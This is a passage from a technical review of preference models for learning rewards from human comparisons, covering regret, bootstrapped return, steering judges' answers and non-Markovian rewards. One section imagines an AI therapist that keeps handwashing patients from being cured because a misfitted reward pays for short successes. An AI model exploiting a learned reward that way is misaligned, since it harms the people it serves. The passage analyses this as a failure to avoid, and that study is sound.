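The regret model assumes that people can tell good decisions from bad ones. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this is less true when judges lack expertise. This is a serious limitation, since people often want to train an agent because they don't know the best way to do the task.

Marklund and Van Roy show how a judge's false belief about the environment can lead a learning algorithm to infer the wrong goal. Suppose a robot on a grid has to reach a treasure on the right, and the judge wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right. The judge will prefer a clip in which the robot heads left. An algorithm that knows the real layout and assumes that the judge does too can explain this choice only by inferring a large reward on the left.

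A model based on bootstrapped return learns two functions from the choices, a reward and the judge's value estimate. The judge's false belief can be represented by a high value estimate at the left edge, which leaves the reward correct. Marklund and Van Roy prove that this works in general under certain assumptions. The judge's preferences over complete futures must follow some reward function, and the judge must prefer one segment to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine after it. They must also expect the effects of any one segment to fade in the long run. Under these assumptions, if a reward function and a value function together reproduce the judge's choices, the reward function is correct, however wrong the judge's beliefs about the world are.

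They tested this with two simulated judges on a 5×5 grid. Both wanted the robot to reach the top right corner, but one believed the robot could pass through an outer wall and reappear on the opposite side of the grid. The algorithm recovered the same reward from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to a tenth of the reward's range, which is a lot for 25 cells. Learning was slower when the judge's value estimates were large compared with the rewards. It was faster when both clips ended in the same state, because the estimates then cancel.

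The next table gives Marklund and Van Roy's conclusions about which combinations guarantee a reward that matches the judge's goals, given unlimited comparisons:

| How the judge chooses | Fitted as partial return | Fitted as regret | Fitted as bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | yes | no | yes |
| Regret, correct beliefs | yes | yes | yes |
| Regret, mistaken beliefs | no | no | no |
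| Bootstrapped return | no | no | yes |

Partial return looks better here than in Knox and colleagues' proofs because these tasks never end, so adding a constant to every reward does no harm. Bootstrapped return is the safest choice in the table, but it can't correct the learned reward if the judge goes by regret and misunderstands the task. The evidence for bootstrapped return is theoretical or comes from simulated judges.

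### Advantage mistaken for reward

Most systems fit sums of step rewards regardless of how their judges choose between trajectories. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens if people choose by regret, so that the fitted numbers are optimal advantages instead of rewards.

Training an agent on the exact advantages would be harmless. The best action in every state scores 0 and every other action scores less, so the agent does best by always taking an optimal action. The discount factor stops mattering, because an agent that acts optimally has an expected future reward of 0. Reinforcement learning isn't necessary, since the agent can pick the highest-scoring action in each state.

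But fitted advantages contain errors, and comparisons between equally long clips don't rule out a constant added to every step. In the task with a reward of −1 per step, moving away from the goal has an advantage of −2 and moving back has an advantage of 0, so a round trip totals −2. If the fit adds 1.5 to every step, the round trip totals +1, and an agent trained on these numbers will go back and forth forever instead of finishing. If every round trip has a negative total, the agent will try to end the trial even in a task where it should keep going.

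Over 1,080 training runs, the sign of the best round trip's total was a good predictor of whether training on the learned numbers did better or worse than picking the highest-scoring action. What determines the sign is still unknown, so a designer can't assume it will be harmless. Clips that run past the end of the trial help a great deal because they push the best score in each state towards 0, though not all the way.

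In 100 small tasks, agents learned faster from the learned advantages than from the true reward, because each step's score already reflected whether the move was good. Picking the highest-scoring action without any further training did better still. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may explain why fitting rewards as if people compared sums of reward has worked so well in practice, even though people don't seem to judge that way.

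However, advantages depend on the environment in which people made their judgements. If a road on the shortest route closes, a reward of −1 per step still leads the agent to the best detour, but the old advantages keep penalising the detour as a mistake.

The 2024 paper applies the same reasoning to chatbots. Developers fit a reward to comparisons of single replies, then train the language model to maximise it one reply at a time, as if the rest of the conversation didn't matter. Choosing the highest-scoring reply each time is hard to justify if the fitted number is a reward, but it is correct if the number is an advantage.

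### Value mistaken for reward

A reward model can go further wrong if it learns the value of each state and that value is then used as a reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how this happens when judges choose by bootstrapped return but the system assumes they choose by partial return.

The example has three states. The agent is usually in a waiting state, where it receives no reward. If it tries to move on, it has a small chance at each step, say 1 in 15, of reaching a middle state, where it loses 1 point per step. From there it can stay put or move to the goal, which gives it 20 points and returns it to the waiting state. The best policy is always to move on, which averages about 1.1 points per step.

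If judges compare single moves from the same state, and the reward model scores only the state the agent reaches, then with unlimited answers the fitted rewards equal the state values, apart from a constant. With the waiting state set at 0, the middle state gets 16.8 and the goal 18.9. An agent that stays in the middle state collects a fitted reward of 16.8 at every step, while one that keeps moving averages 2.1. An agent trained on these rewards therefore stays in the middle state forever and loses 1 point of true reward per step, which is the worst possible result in this task.

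Advantages would have prevented this. Staying in the middle state has an advantage of −2.1, because the agent loses a point and forgoes the average reward it could be getting. A value includes no such penalty, so the agent can collect the same expected future reward repeatedly.

With longer clips, the fit produces a mixture of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a little value in the mixture traps the agent if the goal's reward is large enough and the goal is hard enough to reach again. They expect similar trouble wherever the agent can rarely visit highly rewarded states but can easily return to a promising state with little reward. In Ibarz and colleagues' experiments on Montezuma's Revenge, for example, an agent climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for compulsive handwashing that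 keeps getting patients to delay washing for a minute, because it earns a reward for each short success but nothing more once a patient is cured and leaves.

### Learning the policy directly

Hejna and colleagues derived *contrastive preference learning* from the regret model in 2023. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* explains that the method learns a policy directly from the comparisons, so it does not need to re-estimate optimal values after every change to the reward. This works because, when an agent gets a bonus for keeping its behaviour somewhat random, the optimal advantage of an action is proportional to the logarithm of the probability that the optimal policy gives it. The policy's log-probabilities can therefore replace the advantages in the preference model.

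For example, suppose two clips each contain two actions. The current policy would take those in the first clip with probabilities 0.5 and 0.8, and those in the second with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2. The products are 0.4 for the first clip and 0.1 for the second. In the simplest version, the predicted chance that a judge prefers the first clip is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1), or 80%. Training then adjusts the policy until such predictions match the judges' choices. The method still relies on judges who can recognise good decisions.

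*SP3O*, published in August 2026, also uses no reward model but assumes less about the judge. Its preference model adds the rewards in a segment to the judge's imperfect estimate of the return that the agent's current policy will earn afterwards. A judge who has watched the agent for a while may be able to guess how it will continue, even without knowing what the best policy would do.

Each round of training begins by cutting the current policy's trajectories into segments and collecting many answers about which segment in each pair is better. The share of answers that favour a segment gives an estimate of how much better it is than the other. If 80% favour it, the estimated difference is $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.4. The algorithm then makes the actions in the better segment more likely, in proportion to that difference, and limits how far the policy can move in one update. SP3O comes with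 a proof that, at the current policy, using segments gives the same update direction as using the full task.

Judgements of very short segments depend heavily on the judge's guess about the future. Longer segments show more of what actually happened, but fewer of them fit into the same amount of viewing, so the estimates become noisier. In tests on a simulated running robot, the best segment length increased with the amount of behaviour the judge could view, as the theory predicts.

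The main experiments compared SP3O with Online DPO, P3O and ZPG, three methods that learn from whole trajectories without a reward model. On three simulated robots, SP3O with at least one of its segment lengths (5, 20 or 50 steps) beat all three methods when trials were longest. SP3O also trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, to produce less toxic text, using single sentences as segments. With continuations of at most 64 tokens (words or parts of words), it beat Online DPO and roughly matched P3O. With longer continuations, SP3O reached low toxicity sooner, whereas the other two slowed down.

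All the answers were simulated. For the robots, the simulated judge used the rewards that the agent went on to collect, so it didn't have to guess the future. It also gave 50 answers about every pair. With 1,000-step trials and 50-step segments, each of the 100 updates used 900 pairs and 45,000 answers, far more than people could supply.

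## Changing the question or training the judges

Researchers use regret and bootstrapped return to try to make the preference model fit the judges. They can instead keep the model and get judges to answer more as it assumes. Christiano and colleagues did this informally in 2017, when they told judges to ignore everything outside the clip. Stephane Hatgis-Kessell, Bradley Knox, Serena Booth and Peter Stone tested the idea in five experiments in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (journal version 2026). They point out that even a good model won't predict people's choices perfectly, and that researchers may want a less realistic model because it is easier to fit.

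### Five attempts to steer judges

All the judges learned the delivery game and its rewards before comparing clips of up to three moves. In each experiment, a control group answered without steering, while the other groups were steered towards a target preference model. The table shows how often answers matched the target model's prediction. The last column shows whether rewards fitted with that model produced near-optimal policies more often when fitted to the steered group's answers than to the control group's. The team judged this from graphs, without a statistical test.

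| Intervention | Target model | Judges, steered / control | Match, control | Match, steered | Better learned reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the number | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% | yes |
| Showing the number | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% | yes |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% | no, worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% | yes |
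| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% | yes |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% | yes |
| New question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% | yes |
| New question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% | yes |
| New question, random outcomes | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% | yes |
| New question, random outcomes | Regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% | mixed |

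**Showing the number.** The screen displayed each clip's partial return or its regret, which the game called "opportunity cost". Nobody told the judges to use these numbers, but their choices moved strongly towards whichever one they saw (p < 0.01 for both). The experiment shows how easily people can be swayed, but it isn't a practical way to collect data, because the program would already have to know the reward it is trying to learn.

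In the training experiment, each judge learned to calculate one of the two quantities, practised on 18 pairs of clips, and got feedback on the last 12. Those in the partial-return group were also told what not to do, such as choosing a van because it might score more later. Both groups' choices moved towards the quantity they had learned (p < 0.01). But the final question also named that quantity, for example "which path has the highest score so far?", so the experiment can't separate the effect of the training from that of the wording.

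Training people towards partial return made their answers harder to predict with the regret model. The training had therefore changed the rule they used, because merely understanding the game's rewards better should have made their answers easier to predict under both models. The evidence is weaker for the group trained towards regret, whose answers also fitted the partial return model slightly better than the control group's did.

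### Why obedient judges gave poor rewards

The judges who learned to compare clips by partial return answered as the preference model assumes, yet the rewards fitted to their answers were worse than those fitted to the control group's. This happened because most clips consisted of three random moves, and one van ended its trip early, at the destination or at a sheep, in only 72 of the 500 pairs.

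Suppose two vans each make three moves on ordinary road, and one stops beside the destination. Both score −3, so a well-trained judge answers "same", which gives no information about the 50 points for reaching the destination. A judge who judges by regret picks the van beside the destination, which is evidence that the destination is worth reaching. Without early endings, the answers also couldn't determine the constant that fitting may add to every step's reward.

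To check this explanation, the team added 50 pairs in which one van reached the destination early and the other didn't finish. A program labelled them by partial return. Learning from each of the three groups' answers then produced near-optimal policies more often, so the lack of such pairs was at least part of the problem.

Fitting by partial return had worked well on the answers of judges trained to use regret, even without the extra pairs. This is probably because the fitted numbers were advantages, which can guide an agent well even when they are mistaken for rewards. The team has not tested this explanation. If it is right, training judges to use partial return can remove the information that made the usual method work.

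### Carrying the training to a new game

A real project can't train judges on the rewards of its own task, because learning those rewards is the goal. The team therefore trained people in the delivery game, then had them compare clips from another task, in which a spaceship flies to Earth and the costs are different. Training towards partial return carried over to the new task (p < 0.01), but training towards regret made no difference there.

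Adding up three moves is equally easy in either game, but judges applying the regret rule had to plan a route through unfamiliar terrain to work out the best possible final score after each clip. The team suspects this tired the judges. On seven-point scales, the regret group found it harder to stay focused (2.4 against 1.2, where 7 is very difficult) and rated their ability to calculate the quantity lower (4.6 against 6.0). But 2.4 is still near the easy end, so difficulty with the calculation may matter more than fatigue.

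There was also less room for improvement because the control group's answers already matched regret 73% of the time. The team suggests teaching people to judge decisions by intuition instead of arithmetic. The learned rewards did improve in the regret group, but it is hard to attribute this to the training because the group's choices hadn't moved towards regret.

### Changing only the question

Rewording the question takes almost no effort. The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?" The researchers asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to steer people towards partial return, and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to steer them towards regret. They proposed several wordings and chose between them by vote.

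The question about outcomes had a modest effect (p < 0.05), while the question about decisions had no significant effect (p = 0.69). Whichever question people saw, their answers still tracked the change in state value, so asking about immediate outcomes didn't stop them from looking ahead.

The last experiment added tunnels that sent the van to another tunnel at random, which makes regret differ from change in expected return. To steer people towards change in expected return, the team asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" Neither this question nor the one about decision-making moved answers significantly towards its target. The "start with" question did move them significantly, but towards regret instead.

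These experiments are small, and the p-values probably overstate the evidence because the tests treat several hundred answers per group as independent, although they came from nine or ten people. Comprehension and attention checks excluded 33 of the 60 participants in the question experiment. The training experiment lost 9 of 19 participants in each of the control and partial-return groups but only 1 of 11 in the regret group, so the people who remained may have differed in more than their training.

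### What judges believe the agent can do

The regret model also assumes that the agent will act perfectly once the clip ends. Suppose a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. A judge will prefer the cliff road if they imagine a perfect driver, but the inland road if they expect the car to swerve. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues propose a preference model that replaces the optimal advantage with the advantage under the policy the judge imagines.

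To find out whether such beliefs affect choices, they recruited 259 people and, after attention checks and balancing, analysed 46 in each of three groups. One group first watched a simulated car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, but one in each pair showed a faster manoeuvre that would be dangerous if the car carried it out badly, such as overtaking a slow vehicle instead of waiting behind it.

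People who had seen the crashes preferred cautious driving more than people who had seen good driving did (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis used only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence. A crash video might also make people warier of fast driving in general. However, people's written comments about the skills this car needed were more negative after the crash video, as rated by GPT-4.

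Dandekar and colleagues argue that judges should hold whatever belief about the agent's future actions leads them to give answers that produce the best agent training can achieve. If there are unlimited error-free answers and the agent can carry out any policy, judges should assume it will act perfectly. But suppose a risky move leads to a state where the agent can win or lose equal amounts. If the agent will choose the losing action more than half the time, the judge should prefer the safe move, even though a perfect agent would always win.

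They also prove that if a judge misjudges the value of one action by $\delta$, the trained agent's expected return falls by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.9, an error of 1 point lowers the expected return by at most 10 points. The proof assumes error-free comparisons of single steps and an agent that obeys all of them.

In a simulated grid with cliffs, judges usually did best when they knew how often the agent moved at random. When half its moves were random, judges who knew this produced an average return of −7.4, compared with −8.5 for judges who assumed perfection. When a tenth were random, however, judges who assumed perfection did better, at 3.1 against 1.5 for those who knew the true rate. A belief closer to the truth could also do worse than one further from it. When half the moves were random, judges who assumed only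 a tenth were random did worst of all, at −10.9.

They advise showing judges recordings of the current agent before asking for comparisons, and updating the recordings as training goes on. The recordings should be a representative sample, because shifting people's answers by hiding the agent's crashes would be manipulation.

### Asking for reasons and directing attention

Researchers can also let judges choose freely and ask them to explain their choices. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) collected 350 comparisons of a simulated off-road robot, with reasons tagged as "safe clearance" or "shorter path", for example. People gave these reasons, whereas a program wrote the ones that Hwang and colleagues used to counter misleading correlations.

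One network learned to predict both the choice and the tags, which pushes it to represent the features people mentioned. Some versions also had a smoothing penalty on step rewards that are large or change abruptly, which requires no reasons. The robot then trained on its ordinary task reward plus the learned reward, with a weight of 0.1 or 0.2 on the latter. Three people compared the resulting paths without knowing which version had produced them:

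| Reward model learned from | Success, weight 0.1 | Success, weight 0.2 | Preferred by people, weight 0.1 | Preferred by people, weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 66.7% | 65.0% | 33.1% | 23.1% |
| Choices and reasons | 73.3% | 68.3% | 65.4% | 66.6% |
| Choices, with smoothing | 75.0% | 81.7% | 68.3% | 81.8% |
| Choices and reasons, with smoothing | 78.3% | 73.3% | 67.2% | 80.0% |

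Reasons helped a good deal when there was no smoothing. With smoothing, they raised success at one weight, lowered it at the other and hardly changed people's ratings, but they kept the robot farther from obstacles at both weights. A designer should therefore try the smoothing penalty first, since it takes none of the judges' time.

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) tell judges what to focus on before they choose. For example, their robot might say it is unsure how far to keep a coffee mug from a person and ask the judge to focus on that distance. In a study with 12 participants, these prompts improved the learned reward after ten comparisons and reduced the workload participants reported. Some participants liked the guidance, while others wanted to balance the features themselves.

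Their simulations suggest that those people had a point. When simulated judges considered only the named feature, the robot learned quickly at first, but its progress often stalled or reversed with more comparisons. The judges' answers contained no information about how much that feature should matter relative to the others.

### Does steering change what it measures?

One objection is that a steered answer no longer shows what the judge wants. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* replies that steering changes only how a person uses their underlying reward to choose, not the reward itself. For example, someone can compare two routes first by cost so far and then by likely final cost without changing their view of what fuel is worth.

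The reply is convincing for the delivery game, where everyone had learned the same table of rewards. It is harder to check when there is no such table. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue that people often construct preferences on the spot from cues in the situation, especially on questions of value. If so, there may be no fixed reward for the steering to leave unchanged. Their survey supports this only weakly. Fifteen people rated the harmfulness of two pairs of prompts, and the prompts in each pair differed only in wording. Average ratings within a pair differed by about 18 points out of 100, but the difference was significant for only one pair.

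Judges may also follow a rule they don't believe in. In the training experiment, people taught to judge by partial return rated how often they agreed with that rule at 4.2 out of 7, while people taught to judge by regret gave their rule 6.3. The partial-return group's answers can still be useful if the system treats them as reports of the score so far, but they would be misleading as a record of which behaviour those people think is better.

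Steering is therefore safest when the question is about something definite that judges could work out from goals they already have. It is riskier when the wording introduces a new value. For instance, asking about "better decision-making" might lead some people to reward caution for its own sake.

### Which question to ask

Partial return and regret give the same ranking of whole trajectories from the same start unless chance affects what happens, so judges need no guidance on which to use. The wording of the question matters for clips that stop partway.

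The best-supported question for getting judges to compare clips by partial return is "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" Where judges know what counts as a gain or a loss, briefly teaching them to add up the score works better. With either method, some clips must reach the end of the task early, or getting judges to follow partial return won't help.

The plain question "Which path do you prefer?" elicited regret-based preferences as well as the question about decision-making did. If the agent has obvious limits, judges should see a representative sample of its behaviour before they compare paths. No tested wording reliably produces answers based on change in expected return, so a researcher who needs such answers should pilot several questions and compare them with a neutral one.

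When luck affects the outcome, it may be worth asking judges two questions and keeping the answers in separate datasets, as the paper reporting the five experiments suggests. In the lottery example, answers based on partial return would show that winning is better than losing, while answers based on regret would show that buying the ticket was a mistake.

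## Recognising when no Markovian reward fits the judgements

A better question or a regret-based model doesn't help if the reward model's input lacks the fact on which the judgement depends. If the robot's key is missing from the recorded state, adding a clock would at least stop the endless trips to cell 1, because the designer could then reward the trip only at the first step. But even with a clock, a sum of per-step rewards can't always fit the judgements, as a smaller game shows.

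### A proof in two steps

The robot now acts only twice. Each time it can fetch the key (K), enter the treasure (T) or wait (W), and after each action it returns to the same spot. The recorded state is therefore the same at both steps and doesn't include the key. A judge makes two choices:

- KT over WT, because the treasure is worth something only to a robot that holds the key.
- WW over KW, because fetching a key and not using it is a waste.

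Write $r_1$ for the rewards at step one and $r_2$ for those at step two, so that the reward may vary with the clock. The choices require

$$r_1(K) + r_2(T) > r_1(W) + r_2(T), \qquad r_1(W) + r_2(W) > r_1(K) + r_2(W).$$

The second-step rewards cancel in both cases. Choosing KT therefore implies that K earns more than W at step one, while choosing WW implies that W earns more than K. No rewards satisfy both conditions, and a discount factor doesn't help because it only multiplies the rewards that cancel.

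The failure also puts a floor under the training loss. Let $d = r_1(K) - r_1(W)$. The Bradley–Terry model gives the judge's two answers probabilities that depend only on $d$ and $-d$, so the average loss is

$$\tfrac12\left[\ln(1+e^{-d}) + \ln(1+e^{d})\right] \ge \ln 2 \approx 0.693.$$

The average loss is lowest at $d=0$, where the model gives each option a probability of 0.5 on both questions. At $d=1$, the loss falls to 0.313 on one question but rises to 1.313 on the other, for an average of 0.813.

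The contradiction arises because the two chosen trajectories contain, between them, the same recorded steps as the two rejected ones: K and W at step one, T and W at step two. Adding the two inequalities therefore puts the same rewards on both sides. No Markovian reward can fit every comparison in a set with this property, however long the trajectories are, and the average loss over the set can't fall below 0.693.

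### What the best sum gets wrong

Suppose a judge scores the four trajectories instead, giving 1 to KT and 0 to the others. The sum of step rewards with the smallest squared error gives these scores:

| Trajectory | Judge's score | Best sum | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| KT | 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| KW | 0 | 0.25 | +0.25 |
| WT | 0 | 0.25 | +0.25 |
| WW | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

Replacing a wait at step two with T adds half a point whether or not the robot has the key. The fitted reward divides the value of the combination between its two parts.

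KT still has the highest score, so a robot that is free to do anything behaves well, but it can choose badly when circumstances change. If fetching the key carries a penalty of 0.6 points, KT is still the best choice, with a true net score of 0.4. But the fitted scores are now 0.15 for KT and 0.25 for WT, so the robot skips the key and enters anyway, for a true score of 0. If the key is gone and entering carries a penalty of 0.3, the robot should wait. The fitted reward gives it 0.5 points for entering, so it enters and loses 0.3.

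Without a clock, the same fit assigns 0.375 points each to K and T, and −0.125 to W. A robot that enters the treasure twice without a key scores 0.75, the same as one that does the task properly.

Adding "has key" to the state solves these problems. A reward of 1 for T with the key and 0 for everything else reproduces the four scores exactly. If K also has a reward of −0.1, the totals are 0.9 for KT, 0 for WT and WW, and −0.1 for KW, which matches the judge who dislikes waste.

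### Independence

The judge violated *independence*, a condition from the theory of additive measurement, which studies when a ranking can come from a sum. Independence requires that if two trajectories share a part, making the same replacement for that part in both does not change which trajectory is better. Here the shared part was the second step, and changing it from T to W reversed the preference between K and W. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) describes a similar axiom, additivity, by its consequence for planning, which is that the agent can optimise each open part of a trajectory separately and ignore the fixed parts.

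Independence is necessary for a sum to fit the judgements, but not sufficient. Suppose the early half of a trajectory can be a, b or c and the late half x, y or z. A judge who prefers ay to bx, bz to cy and cx to az can still satisfy independence. But the three chosen trajectories again contain the same halves as the three rejected ones, so no sum fits all three choices. Checking comparisons only in pairs can therefore miss a contradiction that appears when three are taken together.

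Other conditions allow something looser than a plain sum of rewards. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) proves that if preferences satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility and a further one called temporal γ-indifference, some Markovian reward represents them, with a discount factor that may depend on the transition. This works for the two-step game: with a discount of 1 after K and 0 after W, T counts only after K. But over three steps, the discount of 0 after W would also remove the value of T in WKT, even though K comes before T. If a judge thinks that entering without a key is worth exactly nothing, the state must still include the key.

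It's not obvious that judges ought to satisfy such axioms. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) doubts that preferences over trajectories satisfy a related independence condition for gambles, because people often consider what else could have happened. The judge in the two-step game may be doing this too, since fetching the key looks wasteful mainly because the robot could have gone on to use it.

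### When no single score fits

A failure is deepest when whole trajectories cancel, and not just the steps inside them. Suppose a judge compares three ways for a robot to walk and prefers whichever is better on at least two of three features:

| Gait | Rank on position | Rank on speed | Rank on stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Gait B beats gait A, C beats B, and A beats C. No score can fit all three judgements, whatever the designer adds to the state. Majority voting can produce such a cycle even if no voter has cyclic preferences, which is known as Condorcet's paradox.

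*Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) defines an optimal policy for such cases. In its *Markov decision contest*, each pair of steps has a number for how strongly a judge prefers one step to the other, and these preferences may form cycles. A policy is optimal if no other policy's steps are preferred to its own on average over the long run. If the three preferences between the gaits are equally strong, the optimal policy uses each gait a third of the time.

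They prove that some optimal policy needs only the current state, even when compared with policies that use the whole history. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions and an environment that is *unichain*, meaning that every fixed deterministic policy leads the agent into a single set of states that it keeps revisiting. Under the same conditions, a linear program finds an optimal policy in polynomial time. Their iterative algorithm also needs the environment to be aperiodic, so that the agent doesn't move through its states in a fixed cycle. Its shortfall from the optimum then shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of iterations.

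They tested deep-learning versions of the algorithm on 13 simulated tasks, most lasting 2,048 steps, and concluded that these versions learned more efficiently than an earlier method. On 12 of the 13 tasks, their method's confidence interval was above the earlier method's or overlapped it, but an overlap is weak evidence of an advantage. Only two tasks had cyclic preferences.

The contest doesn't solve the problem of the missing key. Its preferences compare only recorded states and actions, so they give the same number to "T against W" whether or not the robot has the key. The proof that policies need no memory relies on this restriction.

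### From a ranking to a reward

A ranking without cycles can be turned into scores, but those scores may not be sums of per-step rewards. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2025) addresses the scores first and then the sums. It assumes finitely many states and actions, trajectories of fixed finite length, and error-free preferences without cycles. The judge may find some pairs of trajectories incomparable, and then each trajectory needs several scores. Finding the smallest number of scores that works is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method for it.

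The method chooses trajectory scores and step rewards together, and the step rewards may vary with the time step. The best trajectory must score 1 and the worst 0, and neighbours in the ranking must differ by at least a chosen gap. Within these constraints, the method minimises the total squared difference between each trajectory's score and the sum of its step rewards. The minimum error is zero exactly when a Markovian reward fits the ranking.

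Suppose the full ranking in the two-step game is KT, WW, WT, KW. The error is then at least 0.25, wherever the program places the middle two. Drago and colleagues prove that, with a single score, optimising the approximate reward loses at most twice the square root of the error. With an error of 0.25, this bound is 1 point, the whole distance from worst to best, so it rules nothing out.

A small error can also mislead. If the judge ranks WT above WW, the program can score KT, WT, WW and KW at 1, 0.99, 0.01 and 0, which reduces the error to 0.0001 with a gap of 0.01. The error is this small because the scores make KT barely better than WT. Users of the method should therefore try several gaps, or ask judges how strong their preferences are.

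### Tasks that no Markovian reward expresses

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that there are tasks no Markovian reward can express. This holds for all three kinds of task they consider: sets of acceptable policies, rankings of policies and rankings of trajectories. A reward expresses a task if ranking the options by their return from the start state gives the required order. They work with finite environments, deterministic policies and rewards, and a fixed discount factor.

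The proof uses two states with two actions in each, and the agent should choose each action exactly once. Together, the two good trajectories contain the same steps as the two bad ones, as in the game with the key. Changing the discount factor or the way actions lead from state to state doesn't make a Markovian reward fit.

Another of their examples is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction it picks. The recorded coordinates fully describe the robot's present situation, but checking whether its moves match requires a record of earlier moves. The missing key is a less fundamental failure, because "has key" is a fact about the present that a sensor could supply. In principle, adding enough of the past to the state fixes both problems, because any trajectory score can then be written as a sum of step rewards, but a record of the past can be much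 larger than one sensor reading.

Abel and colleagues found such tasks in nearly every setting they tested when they drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. A reward could express a smaller share of the sets when the acceptable policies were less alike. They also found tasks that can be expressed in each of several environments with a separate reward, but not in all of them with a single reward. For this reason, a reward model trained on comparisons from two buildings might fail even though a separate model for each would work.

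A linear program can determine in polynomial time whether any Markovian reward fits a ranking of trajectories, provided that rewards may take any value. Each comparison becomes one inequality, and the program maximises the smallest margin by which a reward satisfies them. In the two-step game the largest possible margin is zero, so no Markovian reward fits. The method needs error-free answers, because one mistake by the judge can make the inequalities contradict each other.

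Using several rewards at once lets a designer express more. According to *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), for any set of deterministic policies, there is a set of Markovian rewards that characterises it. The paper gives exact conditions for when this works but no algorithm for checking them.

Sometimes a Markovian reward fits the judgements only because the current state reveals how it was reached. In a tree-shaped environment, only one route leads to each state, so a reward based on the current state can depend on the whole past. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) points out that building such a reward takes detailed knowledge of the environment and that the reward would no longer produce the same behaviour in a different one. A test in a maze without loops could therefore miss a failure that appears once the robot can return to the same place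 by another route.

### When earlier events matter to judges

Early and colleagues describe three situations in which history is likely to matter. In the first, the parts of a task must come in a certain order, but nobody can define exactly where each part ends. Their example is a gymnastics routine, which judges can score without a formal definition of each manoeuvre. The reward model then has to infer how far the routine has progressed.

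Mood can also make judgements non-Markovian. The owner of an assistant robot may want a different style of driving, or a different dinner, after a bad day. Memory can also distort a judgement given at the end, even if each moment's reward was Markovian when the person experienced it. Early and colleagues imagine a holiday-planning agent that learns from star ratings, which may follow the peak-end rule.

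People may also judge an outcome as a whole. A table with one fork missing isn't properly laid, however well the robot placed everything else. One reward at the end is enough if the final recorded state includes the entire table. If it includes only the robot's hand, the model also needs a record of what the robot has already put down.

The remedy depends on whether the hidden state is in the environment or in the judge's mind, because a designer can add a sensor to detect whether the robot has a key but can't add one to detect the judge's mood. Early and colleagues' formulation also requires that the hidden state never affects what happens next in the environment. A key that only makes the treasure valuable meets this condition, but a key that opens a locked door doesn't, because the recorded state then no longer predicts where the robot can go.

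Christiano and colleagues gave their Atari reward model four observations as input, which was an early partial remedy. With four steps of input, a model can connect the key to the treasure in KWWT but not in KWWWT. Christiano and colleagues suggested that in general the reward could depend on the entire sequence of observations, using a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from step to step.

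### Testing for a dependence on history

Real judges make mistakes, so a single contradiction proves little. The researcher needs repeated answers to questions chosen to expose the problem.

One test is to **swap the order of events** by showing judges two clips with the same recorded steps in a different order, such as KT and TK. As with the delivery routes that crossed brick early or late, a consistent preference for one order rules out a plain sum of step rewards, but it may only mean that judges give later moments more weight.

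One way to test whether any Markovian reward fits is to take two early halves and two late halves that all meet in the same recorded state, and combine them into four clips. Judges then compare the early halves twice, once with each late half attached. Suppose they choose KT over WT 85% of the time but KW over WW only 25% of the time, where the first letter names the early half and the second names the late half. The log-odds are 1.73 and −1.10, a gap of 2.83. Under a Bradley–Terry model with any Markovian reward, even one that varies with time, the gap would be zero. With 50 independent answers to each question, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 0.5, so this result would be decisive evidence against such a model.

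The halves should come from a simulator that can restart from a saved state, because a visible jump at the join may affect the answers. The clips must also include the early event. If every clip starts after the robot has fetched the key, the judges may not know about that event, and the test will miss its effect.

**Adding a history feature.** If the crossed clips suggest that the key matters, you can test this by adding "has key" to the reward model's input and refitting it to the same answers. If it does, the loss on held-out answers should fall, especially on the crossed pairs. An extra input can change the fit slightly even if it means nothing, so a control with the feature's values shuffled between clips is needed to measure that effect.

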